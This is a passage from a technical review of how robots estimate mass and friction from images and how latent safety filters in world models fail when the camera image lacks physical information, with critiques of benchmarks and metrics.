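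Although MnRE is called an error, higher values are better, and 1 is perfect. ADE depends mostly on the heavy objects in a test set. APE penalizes overestimates far more than underestimates, and an estimator that returned almost zero for every object would have an APE of about 1.00. Some published methods have an APE no better than this, so APE is hard to interpret alone. MnRE and ALDE penalize overestimates and underestimates equally.

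### Multiplying density by volume

*PhysGS* (Chopra, Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates an object's mass from photographs taken from several sides. Software divides the object into parts. For each part, GPT-5 receives the whole photograph, a copy with the part highlighted, and an image of the part alone, and returns a material, a density and a confidence score. The system combines the answers from all views, giving more weight to those with higher confidence scores, and adds up the density over a 3D reconstruction of the object to get its mass.

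It also calculates an uncertainty for each property. The aleatoric part is based on how much GPT-5's answers for the same material differ. The epistemic part is

epistemic variance = aleatoric variance ÷ accumulated confidence

so it shrinks with every further answer. Thirty photographs of the closed cube would all show the same kind of outer face. If GPT-5 gave the same density each time, both parts of the uncertainty would become small, although none of the photographs contained any information about the inside. As with the ensembles that agreed about the wet-looking road, agreement does not imply accuracy.

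On 100 validation objects, combining the views in this way lowered the ADE from 9.73 to 9.19 kg but worsened the MnRE from 0.561 to 0.539.

*SiPhy* (Le, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) estimates an object's mass from a single image and an estimate of its depth. The system places points across the visible surface, spaced as if each were the centre of a small cube. A vision-language model proposes materials for each part, and an image-text matching network estimates how likely each material is at each point. The system then averages the materials' typical densities and thicknesses, weighted by these probabilities, and adds up the mass of all the points. If a part is equally likely to be steel or plastic, the averaged density falls between the two and fits neither.

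Le and colleagues were surprised to find that the predicted material correlated only weakly with mass, so they corrected the thickness. They use the system's first estimate to classify the object as heavy or light, and GPT-4 then shifts the thickness towards values plausible for that class.

| Objects | ADE without correction | ADE with correction | MnRE without correction | MnRE with correction |
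|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.84 kg | 7.78 kg | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Heavy | 18.86 kg | 15.59 kg | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Light | 2.07 kg | 3.57 kg | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The correction improved the overall averages but increased the error on light objects by 72%. It adds a second estimate from the same image, not a measurement of the walls. A robot arm that handles mostly light objects would probably do better without the correction.

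### Predicting the mass directly

*PhysVGGT* (Paul, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts mass directly instead of multiplying density by volume. It passes one colour image through a large network that was already trained to recover 3D shape and whose weights stay frozen. A small added network then outputs the mass. Another branch predicts friction, hardness, stiffness and density for every pixel. The training images show 8,213 household products from Amazon's catalogue, which lists weights for 7,326 of them.

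Paul and colleagues compared the two routes within the same trained model. Multiplying the predicted density by an estimated shell volume gave an ADE of 10.3 kg and an MnRE of 0.517, while predicting the mass directly gave 4.73 kg and 0.655. They attribute the difference to coarse density labels, errors in the volume, and the way these errors multiply. The direct route can also learn how much a bedside table or a lamp usually weighs, which implicitly accounts for how hollow such products are.

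The next table gives scores on the 100 test objects of ABO-500, a selection of 500 products from the same catalogue.

| Method | Input | ADE | ALDE | APE | MnRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF2Physics, as reported in the PhysGS paper | Many views | 8.73 kg | 0.771 | 1.061 | 0.552 |
| PhysGS | Many views | 8.25 kg | 0.999 | 0.819 | 0.474 |
| SiPhy | One image and depth | 7.78 kg | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
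| PhysVGGT | One image | 4.73 kg | 0.574 | 0.787 | 0.655 |

PhysGS had lower error than NeRF2Physics in kilograms and percentages but did worse on both ratio measures. Small differences between papers mean little here because papers report different results for the same baseline. For example, Paul and colleagues list an ADE of 12.73 kg for NeRF2Physics, almost 50% higher than the figure in the table.

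A link between product type and weight could be specific to one catalogue. Paul and colleagues tested for this by applying their model, without retraining, to photographs of household products from another dataset, image2mass. The MnRE was 0.653, almost the same as before. The median human estimate scored 0.675, and the combined estimates of several people scored 0.754. The links the model learned therefore hold for other consumer products, and the model is almost as accurate as a typical person.

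More training data barely improved the ratio between estimated and true mass. When the researchers increased the training set from 500 to 7,225 objects, the ADE fell from 5.62 to 4.73 kg, but the MnRE rose only from 0.651 to 0.655. This would be expected if much of the remaining error came from information missing from the images, although a limit in the frozen network could have the same effect.

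### Asking a vision-language model

ABO consists mainly of furniture-sized products, with a median mass of 12.7 kg, which is more than many robot arms can lift. Yokomizo and colleagues therefore collected VisPhysQuant, a dataset of about 300 videos of smaller objects, filmed with a phone that also records depth. These objects have a median mass of 0.08 kg, and the researchers weighed most of them on a scale accurate to 0.3 g.

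The PhysQuantAgent method prompts a vision-language model to estimate an object's mass after adding one of three aids to the image: a box around the object, a pair of axes marked with its measured width and height, or a set of cross-sections drawn by an image generator. The table shows the MnRE for two Google models.

| Aid | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 0.778 |
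| Box around the object | 0.747 | 0.806 |
| Measured width and height | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| Generated cross-sections | 0.738 | 0.796 |

The newer model without any aid did better than the older one with the best aid. Both models also outperformed NeRF2Physics on these objects, and neither reconstructed a volume. These scores cannot be compared with those on ABO-500, because small everyday objects may be easier or harder to judge than furniture.

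The cross-sections are meant to account for the hidden interior. But the generator receives only the outside view and a text instruction, so it can draw only what such objects usually look like inside. It would have to draw the same interior for both plastic cubes, or vary its drawing at random. Yokomizo and colleagues report that the generator sometimes adds objects that do not exist, which leads to overestimates. The measured lengths can also be wrong, because the depth sensor's laser can pass through glass and make a transparent object appear too far away.

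In a robot arm demonstration, the researchers used the estimated mass to set the grip force. NeRF2Physics's estimate produced too little force to lift the object, while PhysQuantAgent's produced a stable grasp. The demonstration shows that a better estimate can matter in practice, but it does not measure how often the method fails.

### What the friction tests can reveal

PhysGS and PhysVGGT also predict friction. Both papers test these predictions on a set of household objects in 13 scenes, which Chopra and colleagues say contains six friction measurements, one on each of six objects. The test therefore cannot show whether an estimator distinguishes a dusty tabletop from a clean one. It is also a weak basis for ranking the methods. Chopra and colleagues report an average error of 0.131 for PhysGS, but Paul and colleagues got 0.218 when they reproduced it, about twice PhysVGGT's 0.102.

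Random variation in training also visibly affects scores on a test this small. Paul and colleagues trained PhysVGGT from four random starting points in shortened runs, and its MnRE for friction ranged from 0.767 to 0.847. Chopra and colleagues report a score of 0.805 for PhysGS, which is within that range.

PhysVGGT is trained on friction coefficients taken from a table rather than measured. A vision-language model assigns each part one of 12 materials, and the table supplies the coefficient for that material. Every part labelled as wood therefore has the same target, whether it is waxed, wet or rough. The table also doesn't account for the robot's fingertips. The walking robots rely on the same kind of material lookup, but here it is used to create the training data.

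Chopra and colleagues also tested PhysGS on terrain, using 30 images of seven surfaces. They compared each prediction with the average friction of its surface class, even though friction varied within every class.

| Surface | Mean friction coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber | 0.616 | 0.048 |
| Carpet | 0.583 | 0.068 |
| Concrete | 0.543 | 0.065 |
| Rocks | 0.478 | 0.113 |
| Pebbles | 0.428 | 0.059 |
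| Wood | 0.372 | 0.055 |
| Laminated flooring | 0.311 | 0.045 |

If one concrete floor had a friction coefficient of 0.45 and another that looked the same had 0.60, the correct answer for both in this test would be the class mean, 0.543. An estimator that recognised the class and looked up its mean would have no error, so the test cannot reveal errors on surfaces of the same class that look alike but differ in friction.

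PhysGS had an average error of 0.126 on this test, compared with 0.129 for GPT-4V and 0.146 for GPT-5 when asked directly. All three results are poor, since always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.093 if the seven surfaces were equally common among the images.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing look-alikes. It uses 30 fabrics, each with a measured stiffness. Many look similar but bend differently. From one video frame per fabric, PhysGS achieved an MnRE of 0.553, compared with 0.452 for GPT-5. Chopra and colleagues do not report whether PhysGS ranked the most similar-looking fabrics correctly.

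### Look-alikes in the mass benchmarks

The crucial test for mass would include objects that look the same but weigh different amounts. Neither the papers that use ABO-500 nor the description of VisPhysQuant describes such pairs. A catalogue might contain some by chance, such as a solid wooden shelf and a hollow one with the same veneer, but none of the papers reports separate scores for them. A single pair among 100 test objects would hardly affect the result, because judging the solid object to be hollow would lower the average MnRE by less than 0.01.

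Other tests do not fill this gap. Le and colleagues also tested SiPhy on 19 everyday objects from two datasets of hands holding things, but took the true masses from manufacturers' specifications, which give one weight per product and don't reflect whether a particular bottle is half empty. *PhysGraph* (2026) reports finding no dataset with true masses for several objects in one scene, and its own test uses 25 simulated household objects. The survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* finds no unified benchmark for properties such as mass and rigidity.

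Some newer tests do vary physical properties independently of appearance, but they were not used to evaluate these four methods.

### Tasks where the answer is hidden

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhysCaP*, built robot tasks around objects that look alike. In the first, the robot has to find the one empty can among four. Two are sealed, and two are open with straws in them. One open can is empty and weighs about 15 g, while the other contains coins in place of liquid and weighs about 208 g. In the second, the robot has to find a ripe avocado among two green and two dark ones, where only one of the dark ones is soft. In the third, it has to choose the best item for the bottom of a grocery bag from four cubes that have the same size and shape but differ in colour, mass and stiffness.

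An agent that relied only on vision guessed and did poorly on these tasks. Agents that could measure mass and stiffness with the robot's arm did much better. On the can task, the full PhysCaP system succeeded in every trial with each of three underlying models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Appearance was still useful for deciding what to measure. The full system skipped the sealed cans and the green avocados, and handled an average of two objects per trial in each task. An agent that measured without this planning handled all four. The straw is a reasonable cue that a can may be empty, but it isn't enough to identify which of the two open cans is empty.

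Lin and colleagues also tested how well a vision-language model could estimate mass when given more information, using five objects weighing between 13 and 963 g. The table gives the average error.

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image | 151.5 g |
| Image and joint torques while lifting | 193.0 g |
| Image and object name | 217.4 g |
| Image, joint torques and object name | 134.5 g |

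None of the additions gave a significant improvement over the image alone. The errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 180 g for the image alone, and the model greatly overestimated the mass of the empty can. A formula applied to the torques had an average error of 38.1 g, which is small enough to tell apart the two open cans, whose masses differ by 193 g.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model lacks information and also has difficulty turning physical measurements into accurate quantities. They therefore recommend separate modules that calculate the mass and pass the result to the model. The evidence supports this for raw torques, which depend on both the arm's position and the load. However, a model might be able to do the calculation if given the formula and the arm's geometry, and five objects are too few to establish how large the errors would be in general.

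Lin and colleagues repeated the can task in simulation with four cups, over 50 trials. PhysCaP succeeded in 78% of them. Three robot policies that choose movements directly from images and instructions succeeded in 0%, 4% and 23%. Picking a cup at random would be right 25% of the time, and they report that the policies with 4% and 23% success typically did this.

In the simulated task, the empty cup is always white and the full ones are red, yellow and orange, so colour identifies the empty cup in every trial. A network trained on this task could score highly by picking the white cup, without learning to weigh anything. The policies in the comparison had been trained on other tasks, so they could not have learned this shortcut.

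### What an average score means for one grasp

The highest MnRE reported for VisPhysQuant, 0.806, is an average and does not show how the errors are distributed. Every estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.24, which would be adequate for many grasps. The score would be the same if 78% of the estimates were perfect and 22% were wrong by a factor of almost nine, as with the cubes, but that estimator would fail on more than one object in five.

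An estimator scores higher on MnRE if it commits to one mass when the image is ambiguous. If a solid cube of 1,000 g and a hollow cube of 115 g look the same, always answering either mass gives an average score of 0.56, while a compromise of 340 g scores only 0.34. The measure gives no credit for reporting that both masses are possible, which a cautious robot would need to know.

A high average score means that an estimator is usually close for objects like those in the test. This is enough to choose a starting force for an ordinary product, or to decide which of several objects a robot should lift first. It doesn't guarantee that the estimate will be close for a particular can whose contents are hidden.

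For a grasp with two fingers, errors in mass and friction also combine. Paul and colleagues calculate the smallest force that each finger must apply as

F = mg ÷ (2μ)

where m is the mass and μ is the friction coefficient between finger and object. Suppose that the mass estimate is too low and the friction estimate too high, each by the average ratio that PhysVGGT achieved in its tests (0.655 and 0.831). The calculated force is then only 54% of what the robot needs. Doubling the force would cover this error. If the robot mistook the solid cube for the hollow one, however, it would need almost nine times the calculated force, and a robot that always allowed such a margin could crush an empty can.

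## How a wrong estimate becomes an unsafe action

In a two-finger grasp, a wrong mass estimate produces a wrong grip force through one short formula, and an engineer can check every step. Many newer robots don't calculate mass or a friction coefficient (μ). They use a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will develop under a given action, and choose actions by comparing the predicted outcomes. If the image doesn't show that a bottle is full, the model predicts that nothing will spill, and there is no mass estimate an engineer could inspect to find the error.

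### From the image to the action

A robot of this kind typically decides in five steps:

1. An encoder turns the camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers that serves as the model's internal summary of the scene.
2. The world model predicts the next latent state under a proposed action, and repeats this to look further ahead.
3. A classifier gives each predicted latent state a safety score, which is negative for a failure such as a spill.
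4. A safety filter compares the result with a threshold.
5. The robot carries out the proposed action if it passes, and otherwise a fallback action, such as stopping.

Only the first step uses the image. If a full bottle and an empty one have the same latent state, every later step treats them the same, however well it works.

Classical safety filters use hand-written equations of motion and constraints, mostly to avoid collisions. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies the method in the latent space of a world model, so that a robot can also avoid failures that are hard to write as an equation.

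Kim and colleagues, who built the test with the opaque rice bottle, used two versions of such a filter. In one, the robot learns a value Q for each action a in each latent state z:

Q(z, a) = the smaller of the safety score of z and the best Q available in the next latent state

Q is therefore the lowest safety score the robot will reach if it takes this action and then acts as safely as it can. The filter allows the proposed action if its Q is above the threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. The other version, model-predictive shielding, simulates the next few planned actions and switches to a fixed fallback if the predicted probability of failure gets too high at any point.

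### Hot wax and hidden rice

In the wax task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72 °C. Kim and colleagues trained the world models on 180 recordings of a person steering the arm through lifts, and used an infrared camera to label overheating. The arm's default behaviour was to leave the pan in place, so only the filter could prevent a failure. A filter trained on colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one trained on colour images alone failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

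On average, the colour-only filter stepped in before the wax reached the limit, but its learned fallback behaviour usually left the pan on the hotplate. The robot may have had little reason to learn to lift the pan because lifting and waiting both appeared to lead to failure. For one recording of a lift, the world model predicted that lifting the pan would end in overheating.

This kind of error also occurs in a simulation in the same paper, where a vehicle heats up while it is on a hot disc but the colour image shows burn marks only after it has driven off. The filter drove the vehicle off the disc before it overheated when given colour and infrared images, but made it stop on the disc when given colour images alone. The classifier could then recognise overheating only by the burn marks, so staying on the disc scored as safer than leaving.

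In the rice task, the robot tilts the opaque bottle over a plate, and a spill means more than five grains come out. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training recordings. One world model received only colour images, while the other also received readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger. The robot then tilted a full bottle in 50 trials with the filter switched off. For over half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the colour-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. The model with touch made this mistake once.

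Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the robot can't tell from a colour image whether the pan is already too hot. The rice problem is a prediction gap, because the robot can recognise a spill once rice is on the plate but can't predict it from earlier images.

Missing information is enough to explain the failures, so neither result demonstrates a shortcut. The researchers designed both tasks so that the colour image lacks information. The bottle is the earlier example of visual ambiguity, and the wax is a partial case, since it has often visibly started to melt by the time it overheats. A model might also have learned a spurious cue from the recordings, but the researchers did not test which image features the models used.

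### Measuring what the model cannot tell

To measure an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues calculate how much an image reduces the uncertainty about whether the scene is safe. This quantity is the mutual information between the image X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) ≥ H(Y) − H(P, Q)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(Y | X) is hard to calculate directly, but the average log loss of any predictor, H(P, Q), can't be lower than it. Subtracting that loss from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on how much the image reduces the uncertainty. The predictor here is a linear probe, a linear model fitted to the encoder's output. Dividing the bound by H(Y) gives a value between 0, where the image doesn't improve the probe's predictions, and 1, where no uncertainty is left.

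| Input | Wax: information | Wax: accuracy | Wax: balanced accuracy | Rice: information | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

The colour camera's 87.0% accuracy on wax is misleading because the wax is safe most of the time. In a related test on the same task, about 90% of the samples were safe, so a model that always answered "safe" would have been about 90% accurate without using the image. Its information value would have been zero. It would also have scored only 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe samples.

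A low information value doesn't show where the information was lost. The image may lack it, the encoder may have dropped it, or a linear probe may be too simple to find it. For wax, the first explanation is the most likely, given the physics of the task. The wax values also come from a small test set, one tenth of 40 recordings.

The colour camera scores 0.962 on rice because the label describes the present state, and spilled rice is visible. The measure therefore does not detect the prediction gap. Kim and colleagues test for this gap with a second diagnostic, in which they give the world model three time steps of real observations, let it predict the next 16 without new images, and check whether it classifies the outcome correctly.

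Across all rice recordings, the colour-only model was correct 98.2% of the time and the model with colour and touch 98.5%. Where their predictions differed, the colour-only model was correct 25% of the time and the other model 75%. On wax, the colour-only model was correct in 83% of all cases but in fewer than 7% of those where the predictions differed. A developer who checked only the average on rice would have approved a model that failed to predict most of the spills on the real robot.

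### What the remedies cost

The direct remedy is to give the robot the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues also tried two methods that let the robot work with a colour camera alone.

For the wax, the researchers trained a world model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. This training can't add information to the colour image, and the information value stayed low, at 0.15. The filter still lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The researchers suggest that the infrared images helped the model learn the effects of its actions. Lifting a pan off a hotplate makes overheating less likely at any temperature, so the robot can learn this without being able to tell how hot the wax is.

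It still timed the lift poorly. The researchers report the brightness of the wax in the infrared image when the filter stepped in, on a scale where 0.75 corresponds to the 72 °C limit. If brightness rises evenly over the camera's range of 57 to 77 °C, the filter with a real infrared camera stepped in at about 71 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The filter trained to reconstruct infrared stepped in at about 67 °C, with a standard deviation of 4 °C, so it would often stop a cook who needed the wax to reach 70 °C. The lift rate doesn't show whether a filter lifts too early, because one that lifted the pan immediately every time would also score 20 out of 20.

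For the rice, they left the world model unchanged and adjusted the filter's threshold with conformal calibration, which sets it from examples of known failures. They took 50 action sequences that had caused spills and noted the highest spill probability the model had predicted for each. To let through at most 12% of spills, they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these probabilities. If a new spill comes from the same conditions as the 50, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 6 in 51, or 11.8%.

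The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, so the colour-only filter had to block any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more. The table shows how often the robot poured in 50 trials per setting.

| Bottle | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full (the pour is a spill) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (the pour is harmless) | 18% | 60% |

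Calibration made the robot safer by setting a better threshold, which kept spills close to the target for both models. But it gave the robot no information about the bottle. The colour-only filter still treated full and empty bottles almost alike, so it could prevent spills only by blocking nearly all pours.

The 12% target also holds only on average. If the rice were replaced by a liquid that poured at a smaller tilt, the 50 examples would no longer support the threshold.

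### When the encoder drops what the image shows

An encoder can also lose information that the image does contain. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and there is a randomly placed block. The ball's position and speed come from separate sensors, but the block appears only in the camera image.

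One study compared three ways of adding a safety filter to the same world model. The first trains a classifier on the latent state the planner already uses. The second includes safety labels in the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels. All three filters used conformal calibration with a target of letting through 2% of hazardous actions.

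To test whether a latent state represents the block, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and the same action. Only the block's position differed, making the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

| Latent state used by the filter | Pairs told apart | Hazards let through | Block hazards let through | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
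| Planner's own | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Trained jointly with safety labels | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target overall. However, the filter that used the planner's own latent state let through 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, because the latent state did not represent the block. Its average stayed low because many other hazards involved the wall, and the filter could detect those from the ball's position. Similarly, a filter could meet its overall target but miss many of the failures caused by low friction if those failures were a small share of the calibration examples.

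Mootz and colleagues also explain why such a filter must reject so many safe actions. They group similar latent states and actions and consider a filter that makes one decision per group. If a group contains nine safe cases and one hazard, the filter can reject the hazard only by rejecting the nine safe cases too. To let no hazard through, it must therefore reject every safe case in such mixed groups. These made up 96–97% of safe cases for the planner's latent state and 44–46% for the separate encoder. The exact values depend on how finely one divides the groups, and the trained filters rejected fewer safe actions because they could also distinguish cases within a group.

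The separate encoder worked because the block was in the image, so it would not have helped with the rice bottle. The experiment shows that the planner's latent state left out the block, not that the planner took a shortcut by relying on a misleading feature. All of the experiment's results come from one simulated maze.

Adding a monitor after the encoder doesn't solve the problem. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this for a simple system and illustrates it with a pole balanced on a cart. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the position of the cart, which must stay on a track. In two simulated runs, the latent states were identical throughout, yet the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 1.8 seconds in one run and 9.0 seconds in the other. The model predicted every latent state perfectly, so a check on its prediction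 error would not have flagged either run.

The proof that no latent filter can guarantee safety applies when the latent state never reflects the hidden quantity, the quantity grows without limit, and safety keeps getting worse as it grows. If the harm is limited, a cautious filter is still possible. For example, a bottle can't be more than full, so a robot can treat every opaque bottle as full, though it will then rarely pour from an empty one.

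Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra training term that rewards encoding the cart's position. They estimated how much safety can vary between states that share a latent state, and the median was 0.803 without the term and 0.032 with it. The average prediction error was slightly higher with the term, so accurate predictions are a poor sign that a latent state contains what a filter needs. These encoders received the true physical state, so the study doesn't show how easily the same method would work with images.

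### Predictions that barely respond to the action

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) warns that latent safety filters can confidently classify risky situations as safe when those situations differ from the training data. A common defence is to reject any action whose predicted outcome looks unfamiliar. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that this defence can fail when the training data contain no failures.

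Researchers trained a world model on collision-free recordings of a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle. The recordings covered the area near the obstacle well, but only with steering commands that avoided it, so the model learned little about how steering changes the outcome there. When the researchers changed the command, the true outcome changed much more than the predicted one. The model's prediction for an unsafe turn could closely resemble the safe recordings, so the detector did not flag it.

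A simplified version of their argument shows how the error escapes. Suppose a new command differs from a recorded one by a distance d. The true next state changes by at least m × d, but the predicted one by at most L × d. If the model was exactly right for the recorded command, then

prediction error ≥ (m − L) × d

while the novelty score rises by at most K × L × d, where K measures how strongly the detector reacts to a change in the prediction. As an invented example, let m and K be 1 and let the detector tolerate a rise of 0.2. With L = 0.1, the detector accepts every command up to a distance of 2, where the prediction error is at least 1.8. The less the model responds to the command, the larger the errors that pass.

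Yu and colleagues added a training term that penalises a weak response to commands where data are plentiful. The table gives the share of runs without a collision when a filter checked random commands. The real robot had learned from 60 minutes of collision-free driving.

| Novelty detector | Simulation, ordinary training | Simulation, extra term | Real robot, ordinary training | Real robot, extra term |
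|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to similar training examples | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Learned score of how typical a prediction is | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack without dropping the top one. When the robot's behaviour and its filter came from the same world model, the extra term cut failures from 11.8% to 4.7%, but the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The term makes predictions respond more strongly to commands, but it doesn't ensure that the response is correct.

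This work is about missing variety in commands, not friction or mass, but recordings of physical interaction can have the same gap. If drivers always brake gently on ice, their recordings won't show what hard braking does there. In the rice task, Kim and colleagues avoided this gap by recording spills on purpose.

### Predictions that stay the same when friction changes

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, tested directly whether a world model's predictions respond to friction. They used a simulated two-legged walker and a measure of how far each predicted step departs from simply continuing at the same velocity:

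consistency error = average of (predicted next state − state expected at constant velocity)²

A low score does not indicate a good model, because a model that only continued the existing motion would score zero. Real walking departs from constant velocity whenever a foot lands, grips or slips, so the error should change with friction.

The researchers varied the friction setting from 0.1 to 1.7; training used 1.0. The walker's reward fell from about 650 at 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1. Its gait broke down near 0.2, where the physical regime clearly changed. The consistency error was higher on slippery ground in the physics simulator but stayed flat in the world model's predictions.

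A model trained at a single friction setting had little chance to learn how friction affects motion, so Schäfer and colleagues trained another walker and world model on the full range. The table gives the slope of the consistency error against friction, both on logarithmic scales, with 95% confidence intervals. A slope of zero means the error does not change with friction.

| Friction in training | Slope in the physics simulator | Slope in the model's predictions |
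|---|---|---|
| Always 1.0 | −0.220 (−0.301 to −0.142) | −0.009 (−0.096 to 0.082) |
| Varied from 0.1 to 1.7 | −0.114 (−0.201 to −0.024) | −0.026 (−0.123 to 0.076) |

With varied training, the predictions still showed no detectable response, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The two slopes in the bottom row do not differ significantly. The model also received only five observations before predicting, covering 125 milliseconds, which is less than one gait cycle. If the feet had not yet slipped, those observations may have contained no information about friction. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this and propose giving the model longer observations, or the friction value itself, to find out whether it lacks the information or fails to use it.

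The model received joint and body measurements instead of images, so the flat response can't come from a visual shortcut. The flat response also didn't make the walker fall. The walker trained on varied friction kept a high reward over the whole range because it received new measurements at every step and didn't have to rely on a long prediction. A safety filter that has to predict several seconds ahead doesn't have this advantage.

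### Filtering for the worst plausible outcome

A world model can also predict several outcomes for the same action. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on the egg's mass and the amount of oil, which the robot does not measure. Existing latent filters evaluate the model's ordinary predictions and can therefore overestimate safety.

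Their filter searches for the worst outcome that is still plausible under the model. It starts from the predicted distribution of next latent states and allows it to change up to a limit set by conformal calibration. It also excludes latent states unlike any in the training data, because an unrealistic worst case could make every action appear dangerous. It then chooses the action that does best under the worst remaining outcome. This resembles the CVaR planning described earlier, but uses the worst case instead of an average.

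In tests with a real robot arm, the method reduced failures from 44% to 13%. It does not estimate how much oil is on the spatula, and it depends on training data in which the hidden factors varied. If the egg had never flipped in the recordings, the model would have no basis for rating a flip as plausible, and the filter could exclude it as unrealistic.

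## Testing whether a model relies on appearance

A model can pass a test by relying on appearance if appearance and the physical property are correlated in the test images as they were in training. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) includes a preliminary check of whether a video model's predictions depend on mass. The heavy objects included a dumbbell, a brick and a bag of rice, and the light ones a rubber ball, a foam cube and an empty paper cup. The predictions differed as they should, but a model that had only learned how bricks and paper cups usually move would have passed too. Distinguishing the two explanations would require objects whose mass doesn't match their appearance, such as a foam brick and a paper cup full of lead shot.

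### Crossing look with property

In a crossed test, the tester pairs each appearance with each physical state and reports the error for every combination. The table uses invented figures to illustrate this for the winter roads with snowy or green verges. Estimator A relies mostly on the verge, and estimator B mostly on frost on the road.

| Road | Verge | Test images | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
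| Icy | Snowy | 450 | 98% | 88% |
| Good grip | Green | 450 | 98% | 88% |
| Good grip | Snowy | 50 | 30% | 88% |
| Icy | Green | 50 | 10% | 88% |
| All images | | 1,000 | 90.2% | 88% |

A predicts good grip on nine out of ten icy roads with green verges, which is the most dangerous mistake it could make. It has the better overall average, but its accuracy would be 59% if all four cells had equal numbers of images.

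*Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in AI agents, measures this reliance with a formula that builds on work by Sagawa and colleagues from 2019:

gap = error in the worst cell − average error

The gap is 80.2 percentage points for A and zero for B. If the estimator returns a friction coefficient (μ) instead of a label, the report should also give the direction of the error in each cell, because overestimating μ makes a car brake too late, while underestimating it only slows the car down.

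Low accuracy in the worst cell does not prove that the model took a shortcut, because visual ambiguity can also cause it. If a full and an empty bottle look identical, an estimator's accuracies on the two add up to 100%, so the lower one can't exceed 50%. A tester therefore also has to show that the images contain a usable cue, for instance by checking that people can find it.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) ran a crossed test on V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts the missing parts of a clip. Researchers often treat a large prediction error as a sign that the model has detected a physically impossible event. In the test, a simulated ball drops towards either a solid platform or an opening, and either stops at platform height or keeps falling. It is physically impossible for the ball to stop over the opening or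 fall through the platform.

The model's average error was higher for stopping in both settings, so the error depended on the type of motion, not on whether the motion was possible. A single error threshold, set on separate scenes, classified 53.9% of clips correctly. Accuracy was 80.7% over the opening but 27.1% on the platform, far worse than guessing.

The choice of cells matters as much as the scoring. In a real-robot task in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot has to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. In training, each motion occurred more often with a particular background colour. When tested only against white, the colour more common with horizontal pulls, the robot succeeded 44% of the time and often pulled horizontally, making the upper book fall. An automatic method that compared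 failed with successful runs appeared to identify the upper book as the cause. It could not have identified the background, which was the same in every run.

### Two collisions and a hidden third

*CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) is a test for mass and friction in which the answer can be found from earlier motion but never from a single image. In a simulator, a puck hits a box at two known speeds, and the model receives video of the box sliding after each hit. The puck then hits the same box at a new speed, but this video stops at contact, and the model has to predict how far the box will slide.

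The box's mass varies from 0.15 to 0.75 kg and its friction coefficient from 0.12 to 0.32. Its colour, size and proportions are drawn independently of both.

The physics of an idealised collision explains why two slides are enough. The box leaves the collision at a speed proportional to the puck's, and friction then stops it over a distance that grows with the square of that speed, as with a braking car. So for the same box

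new distance = earlier distance × (new puck speed ÷ earlier puck speed)²

A box that slides 5 cm after a hit at 0.45 m/s should slide about 8.9 cm after one at 0.60 m/s. The model has to measure the earlier slide and scale it, but it doesn't have to work out mass and friction separately. A heavy box on a slippery table can slide exactly as far as a light box on a rough one.

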